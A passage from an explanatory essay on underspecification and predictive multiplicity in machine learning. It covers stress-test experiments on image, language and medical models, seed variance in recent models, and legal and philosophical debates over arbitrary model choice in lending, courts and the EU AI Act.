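Infections peak when $S/N$ has fallen to $1/(\beta D)$, because each infected person then infects one other on average. Dividing the second equation by the first gives $dI/dS = -1 + N/(\beta D S)$, and integrating this from the start of the epidemic to the peak gives

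$$\frac{I_{\text{peak}}}{N} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}.$$

For the disease with one infectious day, $\beta D = 1.25$ and the peak is 2.1% of the population, or about 21,000 people in the city infected at once. For the other, $\beta D = 3.5$ and the peak is 35.6%, or about 356,000 people.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the same equations they then fitted, so no structural failure is involved. The fitting program needs an initial guess for $D$, and that guess determined which pair of values it returned and therefore its forecast. Observing how long patients stay infectious would have helped, unlike a closer fit to the early case counts, because once $D$ is known, the growth rate gives $\beta = 0.25 + 1/D$. Epidemiologists who advise governments use outside information of this kind.

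### Retraining and stress tests

No such formula exists for large neural networks, so D'Amour and colleagues ran experiments. They trained the same kind of model several times and changed only something arbitrary, usually the random seed. After confirming that the resulting models had nearly equal scores on ordinary test data, they gave them stress tests, which check a required behaviour that ordinary test data do not check. They used three types:

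- A stratified evaluation splits the test data into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares accuracy across them.
- A shifted evaluation uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as images from a new camera.
- A contrastive evaluation alters a single input, for example by replacing "a man" with "a woman", and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

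A wide spread of stress-test results among models that tied on the ordinary test points to underspecification, whereas a poor average result could come from a structural failure. D'Amour and colleagues therefore compared the spread in stress-test results with the spread in ordinary scores, checked whether ordinary scores predicted stress-test results, and looked for signs that the differences were more than chance. Their method probably understates the problem because retraining with new seeds reaches only a small part of the set of tied models, as was also true of the retrained logistic regressions of Marx and colleagues.

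### The 2020 experiments

The experiments on photographs gave some of the clearest results. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on many more images. The stress test, ImageNet-C, uses artificially damaged versions of the ImageNet test photographs. The table gives average accuracy at the most severe level of damage, with the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points, in brackets.

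| Test photographs | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The copies of ResNet-50 varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on undamaged ones, but only about three times as much on photographs with changed brightness. BiT was much more accurate under every kind of damage, but its copies still varied.

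Accuracy on undamaged photographs did not reliably predict accuracy on damaged ones, since the 95% confidence interval for every such correlation included zero. This is partly because the models scored so similarly on undamaged photographs. A separate check found that their differences there were about what chance alone would produce, which leaves little real difference to correlate with accuracy on damaged photographs. A deployer who picks the model with the best score on undamaged photographs is therefore choosing almost at random with respect to accuracy on damaged ones.

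For language, the team trained BERT, a widely used model at the time, from scratch with five random seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. One task was to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test used sentences whose wording settles the answer regardless of gender, and measured how much changing the pronoun's gender made the model more or less likely to link it to a profession. The correlation between these shifts and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 in one model to 0.51 in another. Earlier work had found a similarly wide range, 0.31 to 0.55, across different types of model. Accuracy hardly predicted reliance on gender (a rank correlation of 0.08), so a model could be accurate without relying on the stereotype. The seeds used in the original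 training and in fine-tuning both seemed to matter, but the evidence on the original training comes from only five runs.

The medical results are weaker. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies differed only in the random starting point of their fine-tuning. The test used 3,712 ordinary images and 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and it measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. AUC varied more between copies on the new camera's images, and a statistical test that allowed for the smaller sample put the probability of such a result by chance at 0.7%. This is decent evidence, but it comes from one new camera and ten copies.

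Ten copies of a skin-condition network varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. Most of this extra variation could be due to chance. The p-values were 0.29 for skin type II (437 images), 0.54 for type III (2,619), 0.03 for type IV (798) and 0.42 for type V (109). With four independent tests, at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would occur by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the results justify at most another test with more images.

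Underspecification also affects simple linear models. Genetic risk scores add up the effects of many genetic variants, and neighbouring variants are often so closely correlated that researchers can't tell from the data which of them matters. D'Amour and colleagues sorted the variants associated with pressure inside the eye into 129 clusters and built 1,000 scores, each using one variant from every cluster. They trained the scores on 82,309 people whom they classed as British by genetic similarity. The scores performed about equally well on another 9,662 people in that group but varied far more on 14,898 people outside it. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135, which is statistically distinguishable from zero but so weak that results from the British group would be nearly useless for choosing a score for people outside it. A standard method for choosing the variants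 did slightly better than random choice in the British group and no better in the other.

The last experiment used hospital records from 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury. Fifteen models, differing in random seed or in one component of the network, had similar scores. The team then changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These details reflect hospital routine more than the state of a patient's kidneys, so the predictions of a model that had learned physiology should have changed little. When the team moved early-morning records to the night, two models that differed only in seed withdrew 1,700 and 1,663 of their warnings, and only 646 of these were the same.

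### Evidence from newer models

ResNet-50 and BERT are now far behind current models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, worked with recent open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA, which they fine-tuned to reason in Greek. For several weeks they tried to explain small differences in accuracy between training recipes. They then trained one recipe three times with different seeds and tested each model on 1,000 Greek questions:

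| Seed | Overall score | Score on logic questions | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

An ordinary test rules out the model trained with seed 43. The other two score the same on it, but one leaves out the requested final line about three times as often, which matters if the deployer's software reads that line. All three models reasoned in Greek, presumably because the training examples demonstrated that habit so consistently that the model learned it whatever the seed, while training fixed the answer format less firmly. Three runs of one recipe are not enough to show how common such hidden differences are.

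Seeds can also affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares groups of five models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed. In the most extreme case it reports, a small Llama model's score for harmful answers ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful than the one it started from, so the seed affected only the size of the increase. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) finds that scores for human-like cognitive biases vary moderately across three seeds, and somewhat more than scores on a general knowledge test.

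Other results are more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, each from scratch, and found that training followed a very similar course across seeds, apart from a few outliers. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested knowledge of grammar in 3,264 combinations of a grammatical pattern and a training setup, with three seeds for each. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The few patterns with larger gaps tended to be ones the models had learned poorly.

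Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities given by some of the same small models that van der Wal and colleagues used. For part of the training, models with different seeds grew less alike even as each got better at predicting text. The larger ones later became more similar again, but the smallest never did. The models agreed well on common words but poorly on rare ones. This fits the other evidence that seeds matter most where the training data offer little guidance, which is often the case in new conditions. However, the largest of these models had 410 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. Training a leading model several times to vary the seed would be extremely expensive, so the public evidence comes from small models and from fine-tuning.

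Leading models can fail contrastive tests. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) groups different versions of the same prompt and counts a group as correct only if the model handles every version correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did well on single prompts but got only 26% of the safety groups and 25% of the moral groups right on prompts unlike those used in training. This scoring is strict, and one model's results can't establish underspecification by themselves, because they don't show whether another model with the same single-prompt score would have been more consistent.

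In medical imaging, differences between random seeds make it hard to say which of two methods is better. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected earlier measurements in which scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. They then simulated comparisons with a standard deviation of one point. If each method varies that much, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, however large the test set is, and a one-point lead would point to the wrong method about 24% of the time. In the simulations, only leads of more than three points were safe. The measurements came from studies with at most 188 test cases. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation overall on larger test sets, though perhaps not within subgroups of patients.

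### Adding clinicians' requirements to a model

If several models test equally well, a developer can add the missing requirement to the training. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using the records of 85,432 American men treated for prostate cancer. They used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict from 23 features whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment.

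Doctors expect a more advanced cancer to lower a patient's chance of survival, if everything else stays the same. The ordinary model did not always follow this pattern, even after training on 68,345 patients. As the stage of the tumour rose, predicted survival fell at some points and increased at others. Vallon and colleagues surveyed five clinicians and discussed the answers with a specialist. They settled on nine features, including age, tumour stage and the level of a protein called PSA, for which a higher value should never raise predicted survival. They then trained the model again with these nine rules as constraints. (Developers can put similar constraints on scores that predict reoffending.)

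The constrained and unconstrained models both had an AUC of 0.77. To see whether this depended on the amount of data, the team drew 300 random training sets at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constraints improved performance with 100 or 200 patients and made no clear difference with more. At every size, the two kinds of model still gave the same patients somewhat different predictions.

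To check whether the constraints were harmless only because they had little effect, Vallon and colleagues reversed all nine, so that a higher age or tumour stage could never lower predicted survival. Performance was then significantly worse at every size. The data therefore contained enough information to contradict wrong constraints, but not enough to make a model follow the correct ones in every detail.

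The study supports the claim by D'Amour and colleagues that adding a requirement to an underspecified problem need not reduce test accuracy. It doesn't show that the constrained model would do better in new conditions, because all the test patients came from the same database as the training patients. Clinicians also struggled to tell which model behaved better. Six of them compared charts showing how each model had reached its prediction for 216 patients, and they preferred the constrained model 47.7% of the time, no better than chance. They were more likely to choose it when the two charts differed more (p = 0.031), which is modest evidence that they could see large differences.

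Other requirements can be harder to impose. D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, and its score was as good as before. But they could still recover the time of day from the model's internal calculations with 85% accuracy, because other features in the records revealed it. Removing a misleading feature therefore doesn't guarantee that the model stops using the information. Requirements can also be too strict. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* describes a training penalty for treating versions of a prompt differently. The penalty raised the share of safety groups that a model got entirely right from 14% to 61%, but the same study found that too strong a penalty can lower overall accuracy.

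### What stress tests can settle

A stress test can show whether a model meets a precisely stated requirement. A deployer can therefore use one to choose among models that perform equally well on ordinary test data, just as they might choose the model with the smallest disparities between groups. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) extends this idea by working out the smallest test that would decide between two models that the existing data can't separate.

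A test result applies only to the model tested, so a hospital that retrains its eye-disease network with a new seed has to repeat the camera test. A good result may also be partly luck, especially if the deployer chose the best of many models. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines networks for which a computer can prove that small changes to an image won't alter the answer. For networks that read handwritten digits, the seeds that did best on one test set also tended to do best on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For networks trained on the Mars Frost data set, the correlation was as low as 31%. A deployer who picks a model by its stress-test score should confirm the choice on fresh data.

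Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 versions of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then gave them about a dozen stress tests involving, for example, spelling errors, negation and numbers. The results were mostly only weakly correlated, except between tests of closely related skills. A model that copes well with misspelt words may cope badly with numbers, so a deployer needs a separate test for each requirement.

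Conditions that nobody thought to test are a harder problem. D'Amour and colleagues analysed this mathematically for a simplified neural network with random internal features. Two such networks, trained on the same data with different random features, have practically the same ordinary error, but for each network a small shift in the inputs can roughly triple its error while hardly affecting the other's. The direction of the harmful shift depends on the random choices made in training, so a fixed set of stress tests can miss a model's weak spot even if it caught those of every earlier model. These shifts are worst cases, chosen with knowledge of the network, so the analysis doesn't show how often they would occur naturally.

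Teney and colleagues try to find such weak spots before anyone has identified them. They train several models at once and penalise any two for responding to the same small changes in an image, which pushes the models to rely on different features. In one example, three models gave the same answer to a question about a photograph while relying on different parts of it. An expert can then examine the features each model uses and judge which model uses the right ones for the task. The method still requires foresight, because it needs unlabelled images, ideally of the kind the deployer expects to meet, to keep the models from relying on meaningless patterns of pixels.

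A deployer can also look for problems after release by running a few equally accurate models alongside the chosen one. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on about a quarter of ordinary ImageNet photographs of 113 kinds of object, and on about half of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. A sudden rise in disagreement is a warning that conditions have changed, and the deployer can detect it without correct labels or a prediction of what will change. However, this method does not detect structural failures. If every copy of a skin-lesion model had learned to look for surgical ink, they could all agree that an unmarked cancer was harmless.

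## Is a decision arbitrary if an equally accurate model would reverse it?

Ambiguity and the related measures show how many people's results depend on the choice of model, but not whether any of those people have grounds for complaint. Take again the loan applicant whom the lender refuses because model B puts her risk of default at 34%, although the equally accurate model A puts it at 28%. She might argue:

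1. An equally accurate model would have approved her.
2. Nothing about her explains why the lender chose model B over model A.
3. Anyone who imposes a serious burden on a person needs a reason that concerns that person.
4. The refusal is therefore unjustified.

Black and colleagues similarly argue that accuracy used to be enough to defend the choice of a model, because people assumed that only one model could be the most accurate. On that assumption, a lender that wanted the most accurate model had only one option. If many models tie, accuracy doesn't explain why the lender picked one that refused a particular applicant.

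### "An equally accurate model would have approved her"

Black and colleagues note that, in theory, such a model always exists. The lender could build one by adding a single exception to its model that approves this applicant. She isn't in the test data, so unless someone there has an identical file, the new model has exactly the same test accuracy as the old one. The same method works for an applicant who is almost certain to default. If any equally accurate model counts, every refused applicant can claim that one would have approved them, so the claim doesn't identify the people whose refusal really depended on an accident of how the model was built.

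The claim means more if the lender might actually have built the other model. An applicant's rejection depended on something like a random seed if half the models from the lender's own training procedure would approve her, but not if hardly any would. Ambiguity counts both kinds of applicant, so it can greatly overstate how many people have a serious complaint.

The two models also have to be equally accurate, not just close. A lender that decides 10,000 applications a year would make about 100 more mistakes with a model that is truly one percentage point less accurate than its own. That gives the lender a reason to prefer its own model, even if researchers would put both in the same Rashomon set.

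### "Nothing about her explains the choice of model"

The information in her file accounts for model B's risk estimate of 34%, but not for the lender's choice of model B. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. Black and colleagues point out that lenders have to justify their method of deciding only when someone alleges that it disadvantages a protected group.

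The lender chose its model before she applied, so almost certainly nothing about her explains the choice. That would be true even if the lender had chosen carefully. Suppose it preferred model B because that model relies on things applicants can change, such as debts, rather than things they can't, such as age. That is a good reason, but it isn't about her in particular, and model A might still have been better for her. The same is true of almost any general rule, so the complaint depends on whether she is owed a reason that concerns her personally.

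### "A serious burden needs a reason that concerns the person"

The demand for a personal reason is too strong as a general principle, and lotteries are a counterexample. Black and colleagues mention public housing, where many applicants may be equally needy and there are too few homes. A city that draws lots imposes a serious burden on the losers for no reason that concerns them, yet most people would still call the procedure fair. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, describe an employer with 10 openings and 25 qualified applicants. The employer can fill the jobs in more than 3.2 million ways, each of which leaves out 15 people who could have done the work.

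A loan can be different, because a lender may be able to approve everyone whose risk is low enough. When it rejects this applicant, it is claiming that she is too risky, whereas the employer could turn away 15 people without claiming they were unqualified. An equally good estimate of 28% weakens the lender's claim. Her best complaint may therefore be that the evidence about her is poor, rather than that the lender chose its model arbitrarily. She would have the same complaint if only one model existed and its estimates were often off by six points.

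Black and colleagues don't need the strong principle either. They ask for a reason for choosing a model, and that reason can be general. They call a selection process arbitrary if nobody thought about it, perhaps because nobody knew there was a choice. They call it random if someone deliberately left it to chance, and they quote the legal scholars Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky: "the decision to opt for chance must be reasoned."

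Suppose two lenders end up with the same model, trained with seed 42. The first used the default seed and never tried another. The second trained 50 models, checked that they were equally good in every respect it had decided was important, recorded this, and drew one at random. Our applicant gets the same refusal from both, but only the first lender acted arbitrarily in Black and colleagues' sense.

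This distinction has practical value, even though it doesn't get her the loan. The careful lender would have noticed if some of its 50 models treated one group much worse than others, or failed on a new kind of applicant. Black and colleagues also want developers to document the limits on their search, such as money, staff and data, so that an applicant or a regulator can judge whether they looked hard enough. A developer can still invent respectable reasons after the fact, but a written record makes that easier to catch.

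With this weaker premise, the argument shows only that the lender owes her a defensible account of how it chose its model, not that she should have got the loan. The lender can't justify its choice by saying the model was the most accurate, because another model that would have approved her was equally accurate.

### Creel and Hellman's reply

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman deny that a single private lender owes an applicant a non-arbitrary decision. As Black and colleagues summarise their view, arbitrary decisions become a problem only when many decision-makers use the same algorithm and it excludes a person from all of them.

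Creel and Hellman consider what an applicant could mean by calling a decision arbitrary. She might mean that it was unpredictable. If she relied on criteria the lender had announced, she may have a complaint, but the complaint is that the lender broke a commitment. She might mean that the decision followed no rule, but a model is a rule, and it normally gives the same answer for the same file. They think she most plausibly means that the decision doesn't serve the lender's own purposes. Jain, Creel and colleagues point out that no model in the Rashomon set is arbitrary by that definition, because each serves those purposes about as well as the best one.

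Creel and Hellman add that the rejected applicant would have no complaint even if the lender's model were a bad one. Her complaint would require the lender to have a duty *to her* to pursue its own profit efficiently, and they see no basis for such a duty. They accept that a lender wrongs an applicant if it refuses her because of her race, but they don't think arbitrariness is what makes the refusal wrong, since discrimination can be profitable.

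Black and colleagues reply that American credit law guards against arbitrary decisions by private lenders whether or not the applicant can go elsewhere. They cite the legislative record of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which mentions protecting consumers from "inaccurate or arbitrary information" in credit reports. But Creel and Hellman argue that lenders should explain refusals because explanations can expose illegal reasons, show people what to improve and let them correct false data, such as a bankruptcy that never happened. None of these benefits depends on a right to a non-arbitrary decision, so the statutes are consistent with either view.

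Both sides agree that the lender has a reason to use model B, which predicts default well, but no accuracy-based reason to choose it over model A. Creel and Hellman think that having a reason to use B is enough to make the decision non-arbitrary. Black and colleagues also want a reason for choosing B over A. That demand seems reasonable when the decision imposes a heavy burden and the lender could easily compare a few models, but it is harder to defend as a duty of everyone who applies an imperfect rule.

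### Kim's argument that nobody is entitled to a particular model

In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Pauline Kim uses the same facts for a different purpose. She considers an employer that changes its model because the old one disadvantaged Black applicants. A white applicant whom the old model favoured might say that the change took something from him. That claim matters in American employment law because courts ask whether a racial preference upsets people's settled expectations. The Supreme Court allowed one company to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers partly because no white workers had to lose their jobs.

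Kim replies that the old model was never the correct one. Its developers had to decide what counts as a good employee, which data to use and how to treat missing records, and other reasonable decisions would have produced other predictions. Without a clear baseline for measuring his loss, he can't necessarily claim he was entitled to the old prediction. In Kim's view, whether a change is lawful still depends on when and how the developers take race into account.

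Her argument also limits what our loan applicant can demand. She can't insist on model A merely because it favours her, when another applicant could insist on model B for the same reason. But the lender can't say that model B revealed the truth about her either. Black and colleagues observe that choosing by accuracy entitles nobody to a particular prediction and condemns nobody to one. And a person can lack any right to a loan and still have a right that the lender not choose its model for a bad reason. (Whether the law obliges lenders to look for a fairer model is a separate question.)

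### One lender, a whole market and a court

An applicant refused by one lender can apply elsewhere if other lenders use different models. Creel and Hellman would say the first lender hasn't wronged her. Black and colleagues would still want that lender to explain its choice, but the harm is usually modest.

The harm can be much greater if every lender uses the same model. Suppose half of all equally accurate models would refuse her and she applies to ten lenders. If each lender picks its model independently, the chance that all ten refuse her is 1 in 1,024. If they all share one model picked in the same way, it is 1 in 2. She can expect five refusals on average in either case, but sharing a model makes it far more likely that every lender refuses her. Variety helps less if most models would refuse her. If nine in ten would, the chance of ten refusals is about 35% with independently picked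 models and 90% with a shared one.

Real models are unlikely to be that independent, because models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes even when lenders use different software. Jain and colleagues used a case study of places in a healthcare programme to test whether a variety of good models would spread opportunities more widely. Allocations from near-tied models still tended to exclude the same people. One reason the researchers give is that biased data can make every good model rate some qualified people as risky.

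Creel and Hellman argue that this kind of exclusion needs a justification, and that the need grows with the number and importance of the opportunities it closes off. An arbitrary model can't justify the exclusion, and an accurate model that serves every lender's purpose might not either. So on their account, the exclusion can be wrong whether or not equally accurate models exist. Such models matter because they show that lenders may be able to avoid the exclusion while giving up little, for example by drawing lots between models.

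Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 files in which the three American credit bureaus often scored the same person differently. For 29% of people, the gap was 50 points or more. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took this as evidence that many of the scores were arbitrary. Black and colleagues suggest that much of the difference is predictive multiplicity, assuming that the bureaus have similar information and similar accuracy. Differences in the bureaus' records could also explain some of it. A single shared model would remove the disagreement, but then a consumer with a bad score from one bureau would have a bad score from all three.

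Courts are different because a defendant can't take his case to another court that uses a model more favorable to him. By Creel and Hellman's test, a single decision can be a serious wrong here, since the exclusion is complete and his freedom is at stake. They write mainly about employers and lenders, but they allow that other rights can make arbitrariness matter. Kim also distinguishes criminal justice, which imposes punishment, from the jobs and other opportunities that affirmative action cases usually concern. The state has to justify holding a defendant, so it would be odd to tell him that he was never entitled to the model that would have led to his release.

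Using a variety of models helps borrowers but is a poor solution for courts. Black and colleagues note that governments have a special legal duty to decide consistently, and two defendants with the same record shouldn't get different risk scores because they appeared in different courtrooms. Using one model for everyone solves that problem but doesn't justify the choice of model. A court that relies on a model's prediction should at least know whether nearly all good models agree with it or only about half.

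### What the EU AI Act requires for "specific persons"

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that European law already requires information of this kind. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems, from deployers, who use them. A lender that builds its own model is both. High-risk systems, such as those for hiring or medical devices, must meet the strictest requirements the Act sets for permitted systems.

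Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't define accuracy. Frohnapfel and colleagues read it broadly as the system's ability to do its job, citing the European Commission's instructions to the standards bodies. Article 11 and Annex IV require providers to document the degrees of accuracy for "specific persons" on whom the system is meant to be used. Article 13 requires them to tell deployers, "when appropriate", how the system performs for specific persons. From these requirements, Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that a figure for the whole test set isn't enough, and that disagreement between comparably accurate models is a suitable measure of performance for an individual.

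The Act supports this less firmly than Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest in their summary. Both passages refer to "specific persons or groups of persons", but they leave out "or groups of persons" when they quote them. A provider could reasonably argue that it complies by reporting accuracy separately for women, or for people over 60. Frohnapfel and colleagues are more cautious in their detailed analysis, where they write that the assessment *can* include individuals. They also concede that the Act doesn't specify which persons to assess, and that a provider often can't know whom a deployer will use the system on. They therefore propose that providers supply a tool that deployers can run on anyone.

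The tool would calculate a conflict ratio. If $n_1$ of the models in a Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}$ predict yes for a person with features $x$, and $n_0$ predict no, the ratio is

$$c(x) = \frac{\min(n_1, n_0)}{|\mathcal{R}|}.$$

The conflict ratio is the share of models in the minority on a person's case. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. If 100 models split 90 to 10 about an applicant, her conflict ratio is 0.1. For a whole data set, Frohnapfel and colleagues use δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio is greater than a chosen level δ. (This δ is a share of models, not the gap in predicted risk that Watson-Daniels and colleagues call δ.) Setting δ to 0 counts everyone the models disagree about, while setting it to 0.4 counts only people for whom more than 40% of the models are in the minority.

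The conflict ratio is the smallest possible share of models that are wrong about a person, because whatever she goes on to do, either the minority or the majority of them will be wrong. At 0.5, half the models are certain to be wrong, which supports Frohnapfel and colleagues' view that such models can't make a meaningful decision about her. Even at 0, as with perfect self-consistency, all of them might be wrong.

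To obtain the models, they propose retraining:

1. Find the most accurate model of the chosen type.
2. Train many more with different settings and random seeds, each on a new sample drawn with replacement from the training data.
3. Keep those whose accuracy is within the tolerance of the best.
4. Run them all on the person's file and count the predictions on each side.

Step 4 doesn't require knowing the person's outcome, so a deployer can use it on new applicants. To see how much the procedure misses, Frohnapfel and colleagues compared it with an algorithm that lists every good decision tree of limited size. On a version of the COMPAS data, 500 retrained trees disagreed on 48% of people, while the full list of more than two million trees disagreed on 52%. Those figures are close, but the comparison covered only three data sets and one type of model. For higher values of δ, the procedure's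 results were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

A conflict ratio of zero doesn't rule out a good model that would have decided differently, as with any retrained pool. If 1% of the models that the procedure can produce would approve an applicant, there is a 13% chance that none of 200 retrained models would approve her. Also, if the tolerance is as wide as the ten percentage points in Frohnapfel and colleagues' main experiments, the applicant may not be able to say that an equally accurate model would have approved her.

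Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that deployers involve a person in the decision when the conflict ratio is high. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the Act. The articles they rely on direct the information to authorities and deployers rather than to the applicant, so her own question would still go unanswered.

None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, the date Frohnapfel and colleagues give, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, employment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as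 medical devices.

The standards will probably determine what providers have to do in practice, because a provider who follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. If they require only accuracy by group, a lender could meet them without checking which applicants' loan decisions depended on its choice of model.

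## Choosing one model by a second criterion

A lender with several equally accurate models needs some other reason for choosing one of them. It can get one by selecting in two steps. First it decides how much accuracy it is prepared to lose, which defines a Rashomon set. Then it takes the model in that set that does best on a second criterion:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} g(f).$$

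Here $g(f)$ measures something the lender wants to keep low, such as the difference between men's and women's approval rates. A wider tolerance may lower the smallest $g$ in the set and cannot raise it, but the lender may lose up to $\varepsilon$ of accuracy.

The lender could instead minimise a weighted sum of the error and the difference in approval rates, but it would learn only after training how much accuracy it had lost. With two-step selection, it limits that loss in advance. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that two-step selection also fits American discrimination law, because courts look for alternatives among procedures that meet the firm's business needs.

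### Four criteria and how they conflict

One common criterion is a small disparity between groups, but disparity can mean a difference in error rates or in approval rates. Suppose 80% of male applicants and 70% of female applicants would repay a loan. A perfect model would make no errors in either group, but it would approve 80% of the men and 70% of the women. To approve both groups at the same rate, the lender would have to refuse some men who would repay or approve some women who would default.

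A lender that plans to expand might care more about robustness and choose the model that does best on a stress test. It might also require each input to affect the prediction in a sensible direction, so that an extra missed payment never improves an applicant's chances. In the prostate-cancer experiment of Vallon and colleagues, rules of this kind did not measurably reduce test performance.

Another criterion is recourse, the ability of a refused applicant to get a better result later by changing something. Most research on recourse takes the model as fixed and looks for the explanation that an applicant could most easily act on. Black and colleagues suggested in 2022 that developers could instead choose an equally accurate model that relies less on things people can't change. The model that makes recourse easier for most applicants may make it harder for some.

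Suppose a lender tests three models on 500 men and 500 women and is prepared to lose half a percentage point of accuracy, so all three qualify:

| Model | Accuracy | Men approved | Women approved | Gap (points) | Accuracy in a new region | Refused applicants who could qualify by paying down debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 75.2% | 350 (70%) | 275 (55%) | 15 | 73% | 30% |
| Q | 75.0% | 330 (66%) | 300 (60%) | 6 | 66% | 35% |
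| R | 74.9% | 345 (69%) | 295 (59%) | 10 | 71% | 55% |

Model P does best in the new region, Q has the smallest gap and R offers the most recourse. The lender could rank its criteria, and if it ranks the gap first, it will choose Q. It could instead set minimum standards, such as a gap of at most 10 points and at least 70% accuracy in the new region, which only R meets. If it lowers the limit on the gap to 8 points, no model qualifies, and it has to relax a standard or train more models.

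The lender could also weight the gap against accuracy in the new region. If a point of gap counts as much as a point of accuracy, it would choose R. If the gap counts double, it would choose Q, and if the gap counts a quarter as much, it would choose P. The lender can't determine from the data which weights are right.

### The three stages of a disparate-impact claim

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination or the explicit use of a characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group, whatever the firm intended. The Supreme Court first recognised such claims in 1971, in an employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* A claim has three stages, which a woman refused by model P might go through as follows:

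1. She shows that the lender's practice disadvantages a protected group. The approval rates of 70% and 55% would be her evidence.
2. The lender offers a business justification, for example that model P predicts default well.
3. She can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with less disparate impact. She could propose model Q.

Model Q is a less discriminatory alternative only if its accuracy is close enough to P's, and the law has never settled how close that is. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has suggested "comparably effective", and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) rejected the stricter standard for housing. Hays and colleagues note that HUD said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that some added cost would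 not rule out an alternative. The lender could also argue that it needs a model that works in the new region, where Q does badly.

### The argument for a duty to search

A refused applicant rarely has the data or the money to build model Q. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, therefore want the firm to do the searching. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

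1. A firm may use a model with a disparate impact only if it needs that model for a legitimate purpose.
2. It doesn't need the model if reasonable effort would have turned up an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity.
3. Because of model multiplicity, such a model almost always exists.
4. The firm can find it far more easily than a plaintiff can.
5. At the second stage of a claim, the firm should therefore have to show that it made a reasonable search.

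The case law only partly supports the conclusion. Soon after *Griggs*, some federal appeals courts required employers to show that they had no acceptable alternative. In 1975 the Supreme Court said that the plaintiff may prove an alternative exists, and in 1991 Congress wrote that approach into employment law. Black and colleagues argue that neither step ruled out the older approach, and that some courts have continued to consider alternatives at the second stage. HUD put the burden on plaintiffs in 2013 so that neither side would have to "prove a negative". A duty to search largely avoids that problem, because the firm has to show what it tried rather than prove that no better model exists.

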